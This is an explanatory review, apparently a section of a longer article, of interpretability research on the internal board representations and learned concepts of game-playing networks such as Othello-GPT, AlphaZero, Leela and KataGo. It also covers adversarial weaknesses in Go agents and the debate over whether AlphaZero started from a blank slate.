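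The larger of Karvonen's two networks, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. If errors were independent, it would still make at least one illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games, whereas AlphaZero's legal-move mask prevents illegal moves. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, which averages to one error every four boards. Their accuracy on an untrained network was 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy to guess.

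Karvonen's version of the editing test removed a piece that the network was about to move. With the piece gone, only 41% of the unedited network's moves were legal, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. After Karvonen subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the positions of some other pieces, which may account for part of the 8% that were still illegal.

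The network won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which is rated at roughly 1,300 Elo, or modest club strength. Karvonen had trained it only to continue human games, not to win, and its activations also contained an estimate of how strong the players were. In a separate test, its win rate fell from about 70% to 17% when games began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the network continued with weak moves because these openings resembled the play of weak players. Adding a direction associated with strong players to its activations raised the win rate in these games to 43%. So the network's level of play partly reflected the players it was imitating, rather than the limit of its ability.

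### Why the decoded board is evidence here

Reading the board from AlphaZero's network would show little about what the network had learned, because the board is in its input. A probe on the input planes could identify every piece before the network had computed anything. Othello-GPT receives only the moves, and even a single disc's colour depends on a series of earlier moves and flips, so a network that represents the colour correctly must have computed it.

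Maia-3, which predicts the moves that humans of a given rating would play, is the same general type of network as Karvonen's, but it is given the board. Its input includes the contents of all 64 squares (Litman, 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*).

| Network | What it receives | Is the current board in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Planes showing the last eight positions | Yes |
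| MuZero, before a real move | Planes showing recent positions | Yes |
| MuZero, during simulated moves | Latent state and a move | No |
| Maia-3 | Contents of 64 squares and a rating | Yes |
| Othello-GPT | Numbers for the squares played | No |
| Karvonen's network | Text of the game so far | No |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the inference with a listener who overhears your Othello game and keeps calling out legal moves. If you found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your game, you would conclude that the listener was tracking the board and using it to choose the calls. The editing experiments give stronger evidence, because they are like moving one of the seeds and hearing the calls change.

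### Whether the internal board is coherent

These results show that the networks track the board well in the games that researchers tested. A simulator applies the same rules no matter how a game has gone. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests can't establish that a network does the same.

A program can pick legal moves at a high rate while knowing nothing about the board. Suppose Connect Four is played with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and play continues until the board is full. A program that ignored the game and gave every column the same probability would pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

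Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that use longer continuations. The first takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. In chess, for example, White can advance the d-pawn and then the c-pawn, or in the reverse order. The second test takes two different positions and checks that the network recognises continuations that are legal in only one of them. They also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and measured how often it still finished the game legally.

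| Othello-GPT trained on | Same position, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found | Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | Legal games with 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0% | 27% | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The first two tests may be too harsh on the championship network. They treat a move as ruled out if the network gives it a probability below 1%, but a network that imitates experts may give less than that to a legal but terrible move. The last two columns don't have this problem, because there the network's preferred moves were illegal. A few unusual moves were enough to make it prefer illegal ones.

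The synthetic network passed every test, so the criticism doesn't apply to the version that Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues relied on most. The synthetic version also had well over a hundred times as many training games, so style of play wasn't the only difference between the two.

Vafa and colleagues' clearest case against probes comes from networks they trained on directions for routes through Manhattan. In the network trained on random routes, a probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations in only half the cases. A street map reconstructed from its directions also contained streets that don't exist. So a network can represent the current location accurately and still be inconsistent about where one can go from there.

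### Many local rules instead of one general one

Another criticism is that Othello-GPT computes its board with a large number of narrow rules, which researchers found by examining the network's individual neurons. A programmer would instead write one procedure for flipping discs and apply it in every direction from every square.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier work had identified. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's internal board towards showing that player as the owner of B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because a move to A4 can flip the discs on B4 and C4 if the player already has a disc on D4. But the neuron does this regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, or whether there is a disc on D4. Other neurons have to correct it when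 it is wrong.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron would be. In the layer where this worked well, the trees were good predictors for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

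They then switched off the neurons associated with one such line. Outside the central part of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the specific rules that the trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, a mechanism found in separate work that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next and doesn't consist of rules like these.

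Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that Othello-GPT uses more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was complete. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

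*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) accepts this mixed picture, arguing that a network can have a model of its world that explains only part of its behaviour, with brittle shortcuts accounting for the rest. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly calls such networks' understanding "fractured". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original claim more firmly. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, though similar networks could share shortcuts too.

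Local rules and an internal board are compatible. If enough narrow rules together give the right owner for every square, they produce a correct board, however untidy the computation. The comparison with a simulator depends on how often the rules fail in unfamiliar games.

### Trying to force an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, using six collections of games and four training methods, and tested them against an opponent designed to cause errors. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the large collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

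Each network then played Black from 1,000 openings. The opponent, playing White, chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The opponent won as soon as the network made an illegal move. All 24 networks made illegal moves, and most of them lost nearly every game this way.

A network trained on 16 million Lichess games seemed to be an exception, since it made an illegal move in just under 40% of these games. But when the games began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the figure rose to 86%. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the network then made an illegal move in about half of the games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had looked reliable mainly because its own good moves kept the game close to its training data. MuZero's policy similarly keeps the search near positions where its learned model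 is accurate.

Balogh and Jelasity also used their probes to choose White's moves so that the decoded board would be as wrong as possible. This often caused no more illegal moves than choosing White's moves at random. When the Lichess network did make an illegal move in these games, the move was also illegal on the decoded board in about 80% of cases, so errors in the decoded board don't explain most of these illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the decoded board plays little part in how the network chooses its moves.

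Balogh and Jelasity's result may not contradict the editing experiments, because they read the board only from the last layer. Karvonen's probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, and Nanda and colleagues made their edits at every layer. A network could use its board in the middle layers to find legal moves and leave a copy in the last layer that no longer affects anything. The new result is good evidence against trusting last-layer probes, but weaker evidence that these networks don't use a board at all.

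### Training a network to track the board exactly

Of the networks described so far, only some of Balogh and Jelasity's were trained to predict the correct board, and adding this target hardly reduced illegal moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) made predicting the board the whole task. Their networks receive the starting and ending square of each move, along with any promotion, and must output the full position after every move. Each position requires 75 separate answers, covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, *en passant* and the move counters, and it counts as wrong if any answer is wrong.

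They trained four types of network on about 10 million human games, then tested them on new human games and on random legal play.

| Test games | Exactly correct positions, largest networks |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95% to 99.99% |
| Random games, cut to the length of human ones | 96.60% to 99.03% |
| Random games at full length | 61% to about 80% |

The rules of chess are the same in all three tests, and a simulator would score 100% on each. The networks learned something close to those rules, since they were right about most positions in games unlike any they had trained on. They made frequent errors mainly in very long games. Random play tests only some kinds of unfamiliar position, and Walker and Lyons suggest that move sequences designed to involve castling or promotion might expose more weaknesses.

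### Simulators written by language models

Other researchers have a language model write the rules as a program, instead of training a network to store them in its weights. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a language model a description of an environment and a record of actions taken in it and their results. The language model writes a Python function that takes a state and an action, and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. The system scores each program by the share of recorded events it predicts correctly. It then has the language model add lines, correct wrong predictions or fix bugs, using a tree search to choose which version to work on next.

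Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this idea to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. Given the rules in ordinary English and some sample games, the language model writes functions that carry out a move, list the legal moves and check whether the game has ended, as AlphaZero's simulator does. MCTS then uses this program to search for moves. The language model also writes a function that estimates how good a position is, in place of AlphaZero's trained value estimate. For games such as poker, it writes another function to guess what the player can't see.

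*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar set of functions, including one that returns whose turn it is, information that MuZero's programmers had to supply by hand. A generated program could therefore handle dots and boxes if the language model wrote the rule for turns correctly.

A language model can play a game much better if it writes a simulator of the game and a search program uses that simulator to choose moves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote simulators for noughts and crosses and Connect Four, and revised them until they predicted every test move correctly. Search using the Connect Four simulator won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. The paper's experiments cost about two dollars in total. Both games are well known, though, and the language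 model's training data probably included their rules, and perhaps code for them.

Like AlphaZero, these systems receive the rules, but an English rulebook is enough. Nobody has to write the rules in code or in a formal language such as GDL, so a person who can't program could supply a new game.

Compared with a learned model like MuZero's, the program has the advantage that a correct rule for knights works on every square and after any number of moves. Its disadvantage is that it may leave out a rule without the sample games revealing the mistake. If the chess samples include no *en passant* captures, a program that doesn't allow them would still predict every recorded position correctly, but the search would never try the move. People can at least find the gap by reading the code, which is much easier than finding it in the weights of a dynamics network.

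### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also tests agents without giving them the rules, using small video games they haven't seen before. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but it isn't told what the actions do or what the goal is, so it has to find out by trying things.

MuZero learned Atari games under similar conditions, from the screen and the score, but it trained at length on each one. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so an agent can't make up for slow learning with millions of practice games. An agent could still write a simulator for such a game, but it would have to infer the rules from its own experience and choose actions that reveal them.

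Even here, the designers provide some of what AlphaZero's programmers did. The benchmark's code carries out each action, draws the next screen and detects when the agent completes a level. The agent also receives the list of available actions from the start.

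## What the network learns once it is given the board

Because AlphaZero's network receives the board as input, researchers have searched its activations for information that isn't explicit in the input, such as whether a king is in danger. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the chess network layer by layer, at many points during a million steps of training. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who worked on the chess variants, was a co-author.

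### Probing for chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts, including king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from Stockfish 8's handwritten scoring formula. They wrote another 116 themselves, covering features such as pins, forks and pawn structure.

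For each concept, they took up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of a layer, and trained a linear probe:

ĉ = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w and b are the probe's parameters, and ĉ is its prediction. A penalty pushed most of the weights in w to zero, which kept the probe too simple to do much of the work itself. They then scored the probe on 30,000 positions it hadn't been trained on:

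r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value and c̄ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

After 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 blocks could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Accuracy was very low until about 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000. AlphaZero's training included no Stockfish scores or human games.

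### What the input already contains

All of these concepts are functions of the position, which is in the input, so a powerful enough probe could compute any of them from the input planes without using the network. A successful probe is evidence of learning only if the concept is harder to read from the input than from a later layer.

A linear probe can count White's knights by adding up the 64 numbers in one input plane, so reading that count from layer 15 isn't evidence that the network learned anything in training. The same kind of probe can't determine from the input planes whether a bishop attacks the enemy queen. That depends on where both pieces stand and whether anything is between them, but a weighted sum gives a bishop on c4 the same weight wherever the queen is.

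McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes directly on the input. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that 16,384 activations weren't enough to fit anything. An untrained network is another baseline, because its random filters spread the input over many more numbers, and a probe may find some of them useful by luck. Probing for every concept throughout training shows how much accuracy rises above that baseline.

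As expected, piece counts failed this test, because the probe could read them from the input and from every layer at every stage of training. Many other concepts were easier to read from inside the trained network than from the input, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probe's accuracy for checkmate threats rose all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes at least one move ahead, including the opponent's moves, without relying on the search.

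The network can only transform the information already in its input. A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations recovers a concept. Some concepts, such as threats, became easy to recover this way in the early layers and then much harder in later ones. The network may use these concepts in intermediate steps and then discard them, or later layers may encode them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

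Probes for a few concepts never worked well. Most of these concepts involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The probing method may partly explain this. Pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a probe needs many weights to represent them, and the penalty discourages using many weights. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

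The probe made its largest errors in 12 test positions, where it rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. The formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search automatically continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network benefits from taking the capture into account. The design of the search therefore seems to have affected what the network learned.

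McGrath and colleagues measured only correlations. They didn't edit the activations, which researchers later did with Othello-GPT, so their results don't establish that the network uses these concepts to choose moves.

### The order of learning

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from simple concepts to find out what influenced it. When they used only the differences in piece counts as inputs, the weights settled close to the pieces' conventional values by about 128,000 training steps. Material began to influence the value output at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at around 32,000.

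Kramnik reached similar conclusions from the games, before seeing these measurements. McGrath and colleagues had versions of the agent from different stages of training play each other, and gave Kramnik 100 games from each pairing. The version from 16,000 training steps valued pieces only crudely and often lost material in exchanges. The 32,000-step version had corrected this but underestimated attacks on its king, which the 64,000-step version handled better.

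The network's opening moves changed abruptly between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues compared this development with five centuries of recorded human games, using entropy to measure how varied White's first moves were:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of each first move. If all 20 legal moves are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits. If everyone plays the same move, it is 0.

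| Source of first moves | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | 4.32 bits |
| Three networks after a million steps | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits |

Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn and gradually added alternatives, while AlphaZero began with every move and discarded the bad ones. The two trends clearly run in opposite directions, although the early human figure comes from only 135 surviving games and the noise in self-play keeps AlphaZero's entropy from falling very low.

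Networks from separate training runs also preferred different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's main third moves are knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) and pawn to a6. Two of four trained networks gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to the pawn move. The moves are about equally good. The rules were the same in all four runs, so the preference must have come from chance events in training.

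### How the pieces move

AlphaZero's network never receives the simulator's list of legal moves as an input. McGrath and colleagues report that training starts with a million positions from random games, and that from these the network "starts assigning most weight to legal moves". They don't give a percentage, but this suggests that the network learned something about legality on its own, even though a mask then removes any illegal moves.

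Researchers also identified some of what AlphaZero's network computes by breaking each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns, without specifying in advance what the patterns should represent. One pattern in the first block marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later blocks, because each filter combines information only from neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third block represented the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square. Giraffe, the 2015 chess program, received similar maps of attackers as hand-designed input. Most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later blocks remain unexplained.

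Newer versions of Leela use a transformer, which handles the 64 squares as separate items and lets any square exchange information with any other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simpler replacements for the parts of each layer, made of units that each respond to a narrow pattern. One unit responds to squares that the player's own knight can reach. In their sample, it was active on 61.3% of those squares and on no others. A similar unit for bishops was active on 85.8% of the squares that a bishop could reach, and 98.7% of the squares where it was active were reachable.

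These units are weaker evidence of learning than AlphaZero's patterns, because Leela's designers may have supplied some of the geometry. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes the input of an earlier Leela transformer. For every square, it includes a fixed list of the other squares that some type of piece could reach in one move. That network was therefore given the link between g1 and f3, which are a knight's jump apart, but it still had to learn which piece makes which move and how to tell whether anything is in the way.

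### Looking ahead inside the network

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela's network looks ahead without the search, in the single calculation that produces its policy.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller Leela network didn't. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes to h4 on that turn.

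To test this, they changed each puzzle slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the original solution became a poor choice. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the calculation for the original. Copying the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

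Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information moves between squares through attention heads, which are components of a transformer. One head often carried information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, with 22 of the network's 360 heads matching knight moves, 27 matching bishop moves and 29 matching rook moves.

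A probe on the trained network predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy with random weights. Both networks had the same input, including the list of reachable squares, so the difference must come from training.

The selection of puzzles limits the conclusion, because the network may use look-ahead in difficult tactical positions and simpler pattern recognition elsewhere. This network was also trained on searches run by an earlier Leela model rather than on its own games, so it learned to reproduce in one step what a search with correct rules had found.

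*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the network considers more than one line of play, as a real search does, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it represents both. Cruz also found traces of White's third and fourth moves in longer puzzles, though the signal for the fourth was weak and the results varied a lot between types of puzzle.

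*Evidence Against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to Jenner and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stricter standard. The standard is what chess players call calculation, carrying out moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. The experiments with copied activations show that the squares of future moves influence the choice of move, but not that the network constructs and evaluates the future position, as AlphaZero's search does with the simulator's help.

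### Solutions that the network finds and drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same Leela network on puzzles it gets wrong. The network's policy output normally takes the last layer's activations as input, but the researchers also applied it to every earlier layer to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output didn't.

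Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's value output was better after the correct move than after the move it chose. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract a preference for safe play, the network found the solution in 71.7% of cases. Safe moves are usually better than sacrifices, so training would encourage such a preference even though it is sometimes wrong.

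Lin and colleagues describe a simple failure of this sort in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. In the full program this would hardly matter, because the search would soon find the checkmate.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players might not have, then tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

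They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines from the same search tree. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ is those along an inferior one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps most entries at zero. The direction v then represents something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan. For plans that prevent something, the inequality reverses.

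Most of these directions weren't useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on positions illustrating a concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If it didn't then improve on others of the same kind, they dropped the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the rest, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

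The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried further positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

The study had four participants and compared each only with their own earlier results, so it can't separate learning a concept from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The test for novelty is also indirect, because a direction that is rare in human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, may still correspond to something that strong players know. But the results suggest that some of what the network learned is general enough for people to use in new positions, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised good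 moves.

### Two extra stones

These studies all looked at positions that the networks handle well or nearly well, but other researchers have searched for positions that strong agents handle badly. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two pointless stones to positions from real Go games. They placed each stone in territory that already belonged to one of the players and used a stronger agent to check that it did not change who was winning.

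Adding two such stones could make KataGo, using 50 simulations per move, play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Against networks without search, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. Amateur players agreed that KataGo's move was clearly worse in 90% of the examples. In one, Black could kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. With two irrelevant stones added, KataGo instead saved four of its own stones and gave up far more territory.

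KataGo's simulator handled both versions of the position correctly. Lan and colleagues explain that the extra stones made the policy give E1 a very low probability, so 50 simulations were too few for the search to establish how good the move was. Correct rules help only with the moves the search examines, and the network largely determines which moves those are. Larger searches generally made the attack harder.

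### Circular groups

Lan and colleagues edited positions, which an opponent in a real game can't do. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo in complete games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). An early version exploited Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone left on the board as alive, by getting KataGo to pass before capturing stones that were clearly doomed. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won these games under the scoring people normally use.

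A later version of the attacker won outright by letting KataGo build a large group that forms a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save, and loses dozens of stones. The attacker isn't a strong Go player in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human player. Giving KataGo much more time to search made it lose less often, but it still lost some games.

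People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

KataGo's simulator applied the rules correctly, tracking which stones were connected, and would have removed the group at exactly the right moment. But KataGo couldn't accurately estimate, many moves in advance, whether a circular group would survive. The rules define capture but don't specify which groups are in danger, so the network has to learn that from games. Strong players rarely let such loops form and then come under attack, so self-play would have provided few examples. As with MuZero's model, averaging over many positions doesn't correct errors that all go in the same direction.

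One proposed explanation is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a loop, this information could circle back, and the network could count the same liberties more than once. This is plausible for a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made positions with circular groups, as its developers had begun to do; alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them; and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers reliably beat all three defended agents. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional filters aren't the whole explanation, and the other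 two failures suggest that examples of one weakness don't teach the network a general method for judging whether groups are safe.

### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 is chess with the pieces on each player's back row starting in a random arrangement. The other rules are the same apart from an adjustment to castling, but memorised openings are useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to study a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. They report that its rating is about 2,750 in ordinary chess, which is grandmaster level, but closer to an amateur's in Chess960.

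DeepMind trained this network to predict Stockfish's evaluations, without self-play, so its weakness in Chess960 isn't direct evidence about AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's training games all began from the standard position too, so its network could have a similar weakness. Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network for each chess variant they studied, so their results don't show whether AlphaZero's does.

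Lomasov and colleagues tested whether the transformer's chess concepts carry over to shuffled positions. They trained three types of probe on standard positions to recognise six concepts, such as control of the centre, then applied them to 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts.

| Concept | Accuracy in standard chess | Accuracy in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
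| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

These figures are for the most accurate type of probe. Across all three types and all six concepts, the drop ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, often less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

The probes could account for some of the drop. A probe trained on standard positions may rely on features that tend to accompany a concept in those positions, and lose accuracy when those features disappear, even if the network represents the concept equally well. Training probes only on Chess960 positions was inconclusive because there were just 40 examples of each concept. The fall in playing strength is better evidence that the network depends on familiar positions.

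Accuracy also fell in the network's deeper layers, to between 50% and 65% for most concepts. Lomasov and colleagues describe these layers as "alien", but concepts in AlphaZero also became harder to read after the layers that seemed to use them, which suggests a more ordinary explanation.

### Boards of a different size

A person who has learned Go on a 9-by-9 board can start playing on a 19-by-19 board immediately. The simulator can also switch to the larger board if its programmers made board size a setting. The network's ability to switch depends on its architecture.

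Convolutional filters work on a board of any size because they apply the same weights to every 3-by-3 patch, but AlphaZero's output layers restrict the network to one board size. In the chess network, the value output reduces the board to 64 numbers, one per square, then combines them using a separate set of weights for each square. A larger board would have squares with no weights. AlphaGo Zero's flat list of 362 moves has the same problem. The Leela transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied is also limited to its board size, because its fixed lists of reachable squares cover exactly 64 squares.

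Designers can avoid this by using only convolutional layers and global pooling, which takes averages or maximums over the whole board and so produces the same number of values whatever the board's size. Cazenave and colleagues (2020) did this in *Polygames*, a system that beat strong human players at the connection game Hex on a 19-by-19 board. KataGo also uses global pooling. Its developer, David Wu, explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that a single network trains on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19 at the same time. Playing on these sizes is therefore easier for KataGo than playing on a size it has never trained on.

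Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, tested that harder case with a graph neural network, which treats squares as points joined by links and applies the same weights at every point. They trained their agent on small Othello boards for three days. On a large board, it beat an AlphaZero agent that had trained on that board for 30 days.

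## Whether these agents start from a blank slate

AlphaZero's network begins training with random parameters, but the program around it already contains the rules, a search procedure and an encoding. DeepMind's paper on the earlier AlphaGo Zero nevertheless has "without Human Knowledge" in its title and "tabula rasa" in its abstract, and Silver and colleagues conclude that a program can reach superhuman strength "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". They list the exceptions in the same paper, so the dispute is over what a learner has to lack at the start to count as a blank slate, and whether the results show that AI systems do better with less built in.

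### The argument for innate structure

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the phrase misdescribes the programs and that their success points the other way. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, uses "innate" for whatever a mind has independently of learning. In a program, that means whatever the designers fix before training. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four things:

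cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representational formats, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In AlphaZero, the search formula belongs to a, the stack of planes to r and the self-play games to e. Marcus counts the rules and the structure of the board under r, though the rules might seem to belong to k.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or formats (k and r are zero) and almost no innate algorithms (a is close to zero), perhaps just a way of adjusting weights in response to rewards.
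2. DeepMind's Go programs don't fit this description. Programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules.
3. An earlier DeepMind agent, which learned Atari video games, had much less built in, and it presumably couldn't have mastered Go.
4. The Go programs therefore owe part of their strength to the extra structure.
5. Other hard problems probably need innate structure of their own, so AI researchers should study what to build in instead of assuming that less is better.

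Marcus admits that the case for innate structure is weaker than the criticism of DeepMind, because nobody has searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

He also points out that most of the AlphaGo Zero team knew Go well. Ten of the seventeen authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and another, Fan Hui, was a European champion. Their expertise could have entered the program through design choices, but we can't tell from the author list how much of it did. Silver and colleagues report that they based the network on the best image recognition systems of the time and chose the training settings accordingly. They used an automatic procedure to find tree search settings that made the program play better.

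### What has to be blank

No learner can literally be a blank slate, as Marcus acknowledges. Suppose a network has learned from many games that a certain pattern of stones in the top left corner is doomed, but has never seen that pattern in the bottom right. The games alone don't determine what it should predict there, so its prediction has to rest on some further assumption. A convolutional network will tend to treat the two corners alike, while a network with separate weights for every point has nothing built in that would make it do so. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no single assumption is best for every problem.

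AlphaZero therefore has some innate structure, but this is not very informative, because every program that learns has some. The formula also can't be used to measure how much structure AlphaZero has, because it gives no units for a, r or k, and no way to compare a tree search with, for example, a newborn's ability to follow moving objects.

DeepMind's blank-slate claim makes better sense as a claim about strategy, and read that way it holds up well. Nobody told AlphaGo Zero which groups are safe or how to open a game, and it even had to learn not to fill its own eyes. The paper's abstract makes an exception for the game rules, though Marcus worries that someone who read only the abstract might think the program had worked out everything about Go from experience. The title, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", is harder to defend, since the rules of Go are human knowledge too.

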